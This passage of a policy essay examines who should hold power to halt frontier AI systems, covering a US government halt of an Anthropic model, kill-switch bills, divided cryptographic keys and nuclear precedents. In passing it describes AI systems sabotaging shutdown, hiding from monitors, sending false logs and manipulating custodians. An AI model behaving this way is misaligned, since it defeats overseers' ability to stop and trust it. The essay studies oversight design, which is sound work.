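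The government got commitments from Anthropic as well as a filter. 9to5Mac reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls referred to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future releases. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and a significant allocation of computing power. Some of these commitments extended existing work. But Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing models and said it was not imposing mandatory licensing. A company whose best products are switched off can't bargain very hard over commitments that are meant to be voluntary, so the power to allow a restart was probably more useful to the government than the halt itself.

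### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein thinks the government had plausible legal authority, at least on its face, but no standard for using it. The order did not establish how dangerous a model must be to be restricted, who must verify the danger, or what a developer must do to get its model back. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process".

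The lack of a standard matters because nearly every model would fail a strict one. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed. If one narrow bypass is enough to justify withdrawal, officials could withdraw whichever model they liked, choosing on grounds other than safety. The R Street Institute asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every vulnerability, no matter who reports it.

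Officials arguably need some discretion, since nobody can list every danger in advance. They can decide what counts as dangerous and still be required to disclose the evidence to the developer, treat similar models alike and set an end date. The June order did none of these things. Officials also had few remedies to choose from. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for assessing models and proportionate measures for dealing with any problems found.

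Anthropic does not object in principle to the government having this power. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, provided the law guards against political favouritism.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 in the House six weeks after the June order. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a way to slow or stop systems capable of catastrophic harm. The provisions below come from the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the version Lieu's office published, dated ten days before the bill's introduction.

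| Question | Provision |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model's output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down |
| Who can order a halt? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
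| On what finding? | That a "covered incident" has occurred |
| For how long? | No limit |
| What review is there? | The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days |
| What is the penalty for disobeying an order? | Up to $20 million a day |

This is considerably better than an export-control letter. The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must report to Congress on the finding behind it. When writing the detailed rules, the department must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. The company must preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken shutdown need not destroy anything permanently.

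The definition of a covered incident is the weakest part of the bill. It includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control. The incident must already have happened, and it must have happened outside "structured testing". The testing exception could exclude some of the most important cases, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could reply that the attack took place well outside the test. But the bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, so it may not cover a model that exists only inside a laboratory.

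Yet the same definition is also so loose that almost any misbehaviour could qualify. Loss of control includes a system pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum amount of harm. Large models do unintended things every day, so a Secretary who wanted an excuse to halt a disfavoured company's model would probably find one. The company's main protection would then be the proportionality requirement.

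No clause limits how long a halt lasts or sets out what the company must prove to end it. The order stays in force while a request for reconsideration is pending, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Only the company can use these procedures, which excludes a hospital that relies on the halted model and anyone who thinks the Secretary should have halted a model but didn't. The Secretary therefore has less reason to worry about failing to halt a model than about halting one wrongly.

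Some opponents reject the idea of a government kill switch altogether. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The chip's critics warned that other people would try to exploit the government's access. The worry is reasonable for AI too, since a hospital or power company that depends on a model also depends on whoever can turn it off. But under the bill, officials would have to send an order to the company, which can already shut down its own servers, and would not get a technical key themselves. An attacker could forge an order, but that is easier to prevent than the theft of a master key.

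### Who could order a stop under the rival bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that it would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it with the developer. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September. Paul wondered whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The Senate never voted on the bill, so Paul's objection doesn't show how many senators support it. Two weeks later, *Warner vows to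 keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had also objected to an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

Three more proposals had reached Congress by early December, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

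| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The developer | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has already occurred |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | The government | The model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The government | The model is dangerous; a new advanced model also needs approval before release |
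| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | The model is dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

Schiff's approval rule would help most when the evidence is unclear, because the developer would have to make its case before release. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge. That requirement would probably have prevented the June order, since officials would have had to argue that a narrow bypass was an imminent catastrophe. It might also have prevented a halt in July, since the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of a catastrophe. A government that merely suspected a model of hiding its abilities could almost never show that catastrophe was imminent.

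Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June, but a developer also benefits from a test that the government can rarely meet. Congress could let an official stop a model for a few days on modest evidence, with the halt ending unless a court extended it. A mistaken halt would then interrupt service for a few days, and the government would need much better evidence to impose a long one.

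### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. According to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the objection was that a switch in Britain would not protect the country from more powerful systems created in the United States.

This objection is right about the most capable models. Britain could order British data centres to shut down and developers to cut off British customers, but the model would keep running elsewhere. Those powers would still be useful if an agent were running on a server near London, or if British hospitals were relying on a model that had started to behave strangely. The objection is therefore a reason to expect less from a national switch, but not much of a reason to go without one.

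A national government answers to its own voters, and foreigners who depend on a system it halts can't vote it out. British users lost access to Fable in June because of a decision in Washington, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before release. The order made no distinction between allies and adversaries.

### What a state can do that other holders can't

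A government can compel people to halt a system without their prior agreement, whereas a foundation or a trust can halt only systems whose owners have agreed to let it. This matters most when an agent has moved beyond the developer's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm sees nothing wrong. The data centre must then be ordered to act, and only a government or a court can give that order.

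Elections and courts are also supposed to make a government more accountable than a private custodian. The courts have provided some of that accountability. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 26 March a federal judge suspended the designation, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the judge found the designation was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The suspension took about a month, but the June order lasted 18 days, so it would probably have ended before a court ruled on a similar lawsuit. Elections are slower still, and very few people will choose a president because of an 18-day halt.

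The same dispute shows why a government has a conflict of interest when it judges AI developers. The dispute concerned, among other things, whether the armed forces should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. A defence department that wants a model for its own purposes has a reason to keep it running, and a reason to punish a developer that restricts its use. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". His remark doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, since officials did have Amazon's report, but outsiders can't easily rule it out because Commerce does not publish such letters or the evidence behind them.

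Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left three things dangerously unclear: who can use the switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified. Most of the American bills at least name an official or a court, but they are much vaguer about what that official or court should halt. An order to "shut down the AI" leaves out details that, according to Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) in *AI Kill Switches*, whoever issues an order must know: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that part of the system, how to reach them, and how to check that the order worked.

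### Whether an independent agency would help

Many countries give sensitive decisions to agencies that ministers can't simply instruct. An AI agency with its own experts, fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish the reasons for its decisions would be one way to keep politicians from controlling a kill switch.

In the United States, this depends on whether the president can dismiss the agency's leaders. A 1935 Supreme Court decision allowed Congress to protect members of some commissions from dismissal without good cause. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission anyway. She sued, and that September the Supreme Court let the president keep her out of office while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. When the justices heard it in December, most seemed inclined to side with the president.

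The handling of the case showed that a final judgment can come too late. By the time a commissioner is reinstated after a year of litigation, a more obedient successor may have carried out an improper order that the commissioner could have refused. The Supreme Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case, but a body that gives orders to private AI companies would be much more like the Federal Trade Commission. Anyone designing an American kill switch should assume that a determined president can replace whoever runs the agency that holds it.

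Congress could still make misuse harder by requiring the agency to publish its evidence or having its orders expire unless a court renews them. Neither rule depends on the agency's leaders keeping their jobs. Countries that protect their regulators more strongly have more to gain from making the agency independent, but they also have to make sure it will act.

### Boeing and Credit Suisse

Governments often lack the staff to check complicated technology themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out some of its safety checks. These employees know the aircraft better than any official, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing employees helped approve a system on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the system more powerful late in development, and key officials did not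 fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Delegation contributed to the first crash, but it doesn't fully explain what happened before the second. In December 2018 the regulator's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet the regulator left the planes flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. The US government was among the last to act, even though, as the manufacturer's home government, it had the best access to the evidence.

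AI regulators are likely to be even more dependent on the companies they regulate. After the June order, Anthropic committed to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers. The testers will probably learn more this way, but they should also be able to run tests that the company didn't suggest and can't see in advance.

FINMA, the Swiss regulator that never used its strongest power over Credit Suisse, reviewed its own conduct after the bank collapsed. Between 2018 and 2022 it had inspected the bank 108 times and identified 382 points that needed action. It had also issued reprimands and repeatedly opened enforcement proceedings. FINMA concluded that it needed more powers, including the power to impose fines, but a parliamentary inquiry criticised it for granting the bank generous relief from capital rules in 2017.

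FINMA's most drastic powers were hard to use because they might have brought down the bank it was trying to save, so each warning led to another demand for improvement. An AI regulator that could only order a complete shutdown would face the same difficulty with a model that hospitals and banks depend on. Rasser calls for measures between inaction and shutdown, which are usually defended as a way to avoid wrongful stops. They would also prevent failures to intervene when needed, because an official is much more likely to slow a model down than to switch it off.

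### A government in the three test cases

In the fast incident, a government's main advantage is that it can give orders to several developers, cloud companies and data centres at once. The June order took effect within five hours, which is quick for a government but much too slow for agents that spread in minutes. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway system, and they think going to court is the realistic way to compel a halt if companies won't act. Backup generators could also keep the system running, as they did for data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. To do better, a government would need a duty officer, tested contacts at every large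 company, and rules agreed in advance for which systems to isolate.

A government that orders an expensive halt over an uncertain danger doesn't lose the developer's revenue, but it may still worry about jobs, share prices and falling behind China. If a model seemed to be concealing its abilities in safety tests, the Secretary probably couldn't order a halt under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the bill excludes what happens in structured testing. Even with a broader power, an official would get little credit for preventing a disaster that never happened. The 737 MAX and Credit Suisse cases suggest that regulators in this position ask the company for improvements and wait.

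A government does worst with politically motivated halts, because the people demanding the halt already control the switch. A developer or a foundation can at least refuse for a while and force officials to argue in public. Inside a government, only officials can refuse, and their superiors may be able to dismiss them. Everyone else has to rely on the courts. Judges might well strike down an abusive order that lasted for months, but a halt of two or three weeks is much harder to challenge in time. Anthropic's concessions in June suggest that this can be long enough for the government to get what it wants.

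## Dividing the key among several holders

Cryptographers can split a key so that a quorum of holders can use it, but the shares are useless to any smaller group. This is safer than giving the whole key to one company, foundation, trust or government. A sole holder could misuse the key without anyone else's agreement, and whoever captured that body would control the switch. Splitting the key is also safer than giving copies to several bodies, because each copy is another chance for a thief to steal it.

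### How to split a secret

Ordinary padlocks can divide access among several holders, but they are impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the example of a cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open, but no five can. This requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

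Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme takes these steps:

1. Pick a random number, say 3, as the slope of a line, f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0.
2. Do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.
3. Give each holder one point on the line. The shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.
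4. Destroy the line and the original secret.

Any two holders can now reconstruct the line. The first two shares, 10 and 2, are one step apart and differ by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The shares 10 and 5 are two steps apart and differ by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3. The shares 2 and 5 give the same answer.

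A single share reveals nothing about the secret. A holder whose share is 10 can't tell whether the secret is 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or any of the other possibilities. Exactly one line fits each of the 11 possible secrets, so they all remain equally likely however much computing power the holder has. For a quorum of three, Shamir uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and larger quorums use curves that take correspondingly more. Real keys need a huge prime number in place of 11.

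The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new random line through it. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so a thief who steals only one share between changes never collects a quorum, provided the holders destroy their old shares.

### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir gives the example of a company that requires three executives to sign a cheque. They insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the whole key, signs the cheque and then destroys its copy of the key. Anyone who has tampered with the machine can take the key while it is whole. This would be a serious weakness in a kill switch that signs chip licences every few days, because the key would be rebuilt each time.

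A threshold signature avoids the problem. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes holders who each compute with their own share and combine only the results. In a rough version using the toy numbers, the secret is 7 and the shares are 10 and 2. Suppose signing a message means multiplying the secret by 4, which gives 28, or 6 modulo 11. The secret always equals twice the first share minus the second (2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7). So the first holder sends 4 × 2 × 10 = 80, which becomes 3, and the second sends 4 × −2 = −8, which also becomes 3. These add up to 6, the same signature, without anyone rebuilding the secret.

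In this toy version anyone could work backwards from the result to the key. Real schemes prevent this by masking each part with a random number that the holder uses only once. One of them is FROST, which the IETF, an internet standards body, has specified. It takes two rounds of messages, so computers could finish in seconds once the holders had agreed. FROST is secure only if an attacker controls fewer holders than the quorum.

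A threshold signature looks like an ordinary signature, so it weakens accountability by hiding which holders approved. A simpler alternative is to have each holder sign with a separate key and have the shutdown mechanism count the signatures. This is less elegant, but it lets outsiders see who voted to halt an AI system, which is probably worth it unless the holders need secrecy for their own safety.

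### What a quorum does to the two errors

Suppose five holders vote on proposals to halt a system. Each approves a justified halt with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.05, and each decides independently. With a quorum of three, a justified halt goes ahead if three, four or five holders approve, and those probabilities add up to 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

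| Quorum | Chance that a justified halt goes ahead | Chance that an unjustified halt goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.226 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.023 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.00003 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.0000003 |

The main argument for dividing a key is that requiring three of five holders to agree on a halt is better than relying on a single holder, both at stopping dangerous systems and at avoiding wrongful stops. Requiring all five to agree is much worse than a single holder at stopping dangerous systems, because any one of them can block a halt by being timid, asleep or bribed. Letting any one of the five order a halt makes wrongful stops more likely. If somebody raised a false alarm every week, a one-of-five rule would produce about a dozen wrongful stops a year, and a three-of-five rule would produce one in about 17 years.

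### When the holders are not independent

These figures no longer hold if the holders have something in common. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that one funder or government controls all five and wants a wrongful stop. With a quorum of three, the chance of a wrongful stop rises from 0.0012 to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 0.021, roughly eighteen times as high. A stricter quorum helps very little when such correlated capture is the main danger. Requiring all five to agree would lower the chance of a wrongful stop only to 0.020, and 41 per cent of justified halts would then fail.

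Someone who controls two of the five holders needs only one more vote, and one of the other three will supply it by mistake about 14 per cent of the time.

Holders can also fail together even if none has been captured. If all five rely on the developer's safety report, and the report has a 20 per cent chance of omitting the crucial finding, at least 20 per cent of justified halts will fail whatever the quorum. An extra holder who can run separate tests therefore adds much more protection than one who reads the same report.

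Anyone choosing holders should list every government, funder, employer and supplier that could put pressure on them, and count how many holders each could influence. Ideally, none could influence more than one. Under a three-of-five rule, anyone who controls three holders' decisions can both force a halt and prevent one. Choosing people from different professions is not enough to make the holders independent. If a judge, a physicist and a former minister all live in one country and draw fees from one foundation, either that country's government or the foundation could put pressure on all three.

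### Different quorums for stopping and restarting

A three-day halt to a safe system costs money and causes inconvenience, whereas restarting a dangerous one may do irreparable harm. That suggests a low quorum for stopping and a higher one for restarting. But if any two of five holders can stop a system and four must agree to restart it, the two who ordered the halt can block the restart indefinitely. Anyone who controls two holders can therefore impose a permanent ban.

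A time limit would fix most of this. Two holders could order a halt that ended after three days unless a third agreed to extend it. But a dangerous system would run again if no third holder had agreed by then. That risk seems acceptable if the system has only worried people so far, and much less so if it has already attacked somebody.

Under renewable authorisation, if one key signs every licence, the number of holders needed to keep the system running determines the number needed to stop it. If four of five holders must sign, any two can stop the system by refusing. In general, the two numbers add up to one more than the number of holders. Absence has the same effect as refusal. If each holder misses one renewal in ten through illness or travel, a four-of-five renewal fails about 8 per cent of the time, which with daily licences means an accidental shutdown roughly every twelve days. Longer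 licences would make accidental shutdowns rarer, but a refusal would take longer to stop the system.

### The internet's root signing key

The best-documented divided key protects the domain name system, which translates names like example.com into network addresses. Computers can check that an answer is genuine by following a chain of signatures back to a single root key. IANA, the part of the internet body ICANN that manages the top of the system, keeps that key in special hardware at sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

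IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate the hardware at a site. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them must cooperate to recover it after a disaster. None of these people may have ties to ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which works with them on the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current officers from 13 countries. Only one officer is American, but both sites are in the United States, so a single government could seize all the hardware.

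Each officer has a metal key to a deposit box at the site, not a piece of the root key. The box holds a smartcard, and opening it also requires a guard key that a staff member keeps. The published policy gives the PIN for every card as 11223344, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the people watching. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer describes checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags.

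They normally meet four times a year, and each ceremony provides signatures for about three months. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony was due, staff found that a safe would not open. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that a locksmith drilled for 20 hours. The ceremony took place four days late, but the delay did not interrupt the service. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) notes that the Virginia site could have been used instead.

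The pandemic was a harder test because in April 2020 four officers posted their keys to staff in California, who opened the boxes while the officers watched online. The Register reports that staff had also considered drilling the boxes. The outsiders' keys therefore can't physically prevent IANA from using the root key, although they make secret use very difficult. The officers' consent and the public video preserved a good deal of accountability, but for one day the operator's own staff had in one room everything they needed to use the root key.

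The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, which was sensible for domain names. For an AI system under renewable authorisation, signing nine months of licences in advance would mean giving up the power to stop it until they expired.

IANA changed the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. The first change, in 2018, came a year late because many network operators hadn't updated their systems, according to ICANN. For the second change, IANA abandoned a key from 2023 before using it, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The officers came from 13 countries, but they had all been relying on one supplier for the signing hardware. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that this hardware would have gone out of support before the 2023 key went out of use, so the operators had to switch to another manufacturer.

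The main difference between the root key and an AI kill switch is that the root key's holders confirm that staff followed a script, and never have to judge whether the domain name system has become too dangerous to run. They also work to a timetable, since IANA's policy allows 30 days' notice for a ceremony. The arrangement is good evidence that strangers can guard a key together for 16 years, but very little evidence about whether they could agree to use one in a crisis.

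### Two people for a nuclear weapon

The US Air Force does not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, from The President and the Bomb, quotes the rule's purpose, which is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act". The Air Force counts it as a violation if someone alone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they do nothing. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

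The two-person rule guards against a catastrophic act by ensuring that nothing happens when the two people disagree, but an AI kill switch is for cases where doing nothing may be the catastrophe. With the probabilities used above, a two-of-two rule would let through only 0.25 per cent of unjustified halts but would block 19 per cent of justified ones. The Air Force allows a lone person to act in emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon. The rule also governs only how crews carry out a launch, since the president can decide to launch alone. An AI company could similarly require two engineers to operate the switch while leaving the decision to its chief executive.

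The rule requires each member of the team to know the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act", and that requirement would transfer well. By that standard, a holder who can't understand the evidence about a model wouldn't count towards the quorum.

### Elected councils on blockchains

Blockchain networks have come closer to an emergency stop with a divided key. Arbitrum One is a network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain. People who own Arbitrum's tokens govern the network by vote through an organisation called Arbitrum DAO. They elect the 12 members of its Security Council and can remove them. Any nine members together can change the network's core software immediately, without waiting for a vote.

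On 18 April 2026 attackers, probably from North Korea, stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service. Late on 20 April Arbitrum's Security Council froze about $71 million of it that had reached Arbitrum, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council added a function that let it impersonate the thief's account, moved the money to an address that nobody could use, and restored the original software, all in one step.

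Most replies on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the freeze, but several people were alarmed by how the council had done it. Robby Greenfield pointed out that nothing prevents the council from adding the same function again for another purpose. Others asked for published criteria and wanted to know whether the authorities had requested the freeze. They were right to worry, because a body that can impersonate anyone on a network holds much more than a kill switch. An AI custodian whose key could also alter a model would raise the same problem. The naming service ENS DAO gives its council narrower powers. Any four of the eight members can cancel a malicious proposal, but they can't start anything, and the council's mandate ends unless voters renew it.

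Arbitrum also has unequal quorums in practice. Nine people froze the money overnight, but releasing it requires a vote by token holders. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Granted Liability Reprieve in North Korea Asset Forfeiture Case* reported in May that the process would take at least another 30 days.

In a second emergency, that May, a flaw could have blocked Arbitrum's own voting system. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's timeline, the fix took effect about 66 hours after the first message to the council. The council spent only the last 40 minutes signing and executing it, after a long period of review and preparation. Nobody was in a great hurry, because an attack would have had to wait seven days in a queue.

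A council overseeing AI would have a harder job than Arbitrum's. Everyone could see the stolen money on a public ledger, the software acted automatically on the signatures, and returning the money could undo a mistaken freeze. Evidence about an AI model is usually private and open to dispute, and a hospital can't get back the hours it spends without a system that was shut down by mistake. Elections also need voters who pay attention. *Ratification of Security Council Election Process Improvements*, a proposal on Arbitrum's forum, says that six-monthly elections have tired out both voters and candidates.

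### Encrypting the system itself

A divided key can stop a stolen copy of a model only if the copy also needs the key. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a design meant to meet this condition. Developers would train and run the system entirely in encrypted form, using techniques that allow a computer to work on data it can't read. Custodians would hold shares of the key, and a quorum would have to take part whenever anyone sent the system a readable question or read its answer. If the custodians saw signs of bad behaviour, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible. The system could then no longer make sense of the world or usefully act on it.

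The proposal's merit is that stolen weights would be useless without the key. The proposal acknowledges that it would need enormous computing power and that passing every question and answer through the custodians would create a bottleneck. The system also couldn't be restarted once enough shares were destroyed, so with a three-of-five key, any three custodians who panicked could permanently shut down a useful system.

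Several commenters objected that the weak point was people, not encryption. People have to read the system's output to judge it, so a clever system could persuade them that it was harmless, or threaten enough of them to get a quorum. One commenter added that a physical switch with several keys would work nearly as well. The author agreed that "humans are the weakest link" and called the scheme a marginal improvement, but argued that custodians are hard to threaten if their names are secret. Anonymity would protect the custodians from the system and from governments, but it would also remove almost all their accountability, because nobody could question or dismiss them. They could also still be fooled by what they read.

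### A quorum under pressure

A threshold signature has one clear advantage in the fast incident, because operators at several firms can check an order against a single public key without having to verify the caller's identity. Waking the holders takes longer than the cryptography. If each of five holders has an even chance of answering within ten minutes at night, at least three will answer half the time, and at least one will answer 97 per cent of the time. At the same odds, Arbitrum's requirement of nine signatures from twelve holders would be met 7 per cent of the time. A sensible rule would let any one holder on duty order a halt of a few hours and require a quorum to extend it. This would allow more wrongful halts, but they would be short.

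Time is less of a problem when doubts about a model develop slowly and a halt would be expensive. Sharing the decision may make each holder braver, since a company can't easily blame or punish one person for the loss. But it may also let each holder wait for someone else to speak up, as riders did at the escalator near Boston. Publishing each holder's vote and reasons would help counter this. A larger problem is that the holders all depend on the developer's evidence, and paying for separate tests would do more good than adding two holders.

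A divided key offers some protection against a political order to restart or license a dangerous system, because officials would need a quorum and may be able to compel only one or two holders. It protects much less against an order to stop. Officials can give that order directly to the developer, as they did in June 2026. Under a four-of-five renewal rule, they could also block renewal by forbidding two holders to sign.

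A quorum also doesn't put its holders beyond the reach of courts. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that soon after Arbitrum's council froze the stolen money, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea and Iran served a restraining notice to stop it from being moved. A judge later allowed the transfer to the victims' recovery effort. Because the council had shown that it could move the money, anyone with a claim to it had somebody to pursue.

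## A council of states as holder

If several governments each held a share of a divided key, none could force the others to sign or stop them from signing. States might want this arrangement because each fears stopping while a rival continues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States halted frontier AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. The United States and China are each very unlikely to let the other hold a switch for their systems, so any switch covering both countries would have to be held jointly.

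A council of states could have three powers. It could verify what members are doing by counting chips and inspecting data centres, order members to halt systems themselves, or halt systems directly through chips or data centres it controls. Verification mainly requires a state to give up some secrecy, whereas a direct switch gives other states some control over part of its economy, and perhaps its defences.

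### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to hand atomic energy over to an international body. A group led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had worked out the idea that March. The group doubted that inspectors could catch cheats as long as each country ran its own plants, so it wanted an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread the plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would still have plants on theirs.

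The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Under an added provision, countries that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it. Acheson thought this provision was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and keeping the veto. He had some reason to distrust Baruch's plan, because countries friendly to the United States had a comfortable majority in the UN and the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes. It would also have to open its territory to outsiders while the Americans kept their bombs until the controls were working. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with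 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The veto was not the only reason for the failure, since Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and might have refused any version. But the dispute shows why a shared switch is so hard to design. The Soviet Union wouldn't join without a veto because the council could then have acted against it. The order of the steps was a separate problem, because the country that is ahead wants inspections before it gives anything up, while the country that is behind wants the other to give something up first. The United States and China would probably have the same argument about AI.

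### Inspection without enforcement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, has much weaker powers than Baruch's proposed authority. It is good at verification. Scher and colleagues note that it monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses about 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Its 35-member board can decide by majority vote, with no vetoes, that a country has broken its safeguards agreement. But the agency can't shut down a reactor. It can withdraw its own assistance, but beyond that it mostly has to report the breach to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

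In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions for its nuclear programme until after it tested a bomb in October 2006. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the first sanctions followed 15 months later. In both cases the inspectors raised the alarm in good time, but the governments that could act disagreed about what to do.

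Governments sometimes act without the Council. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Force was faster than sanctions, but Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. An AI agreement that relied on force as a last resort could likewise lose its inspectors when it most needed them.

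### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

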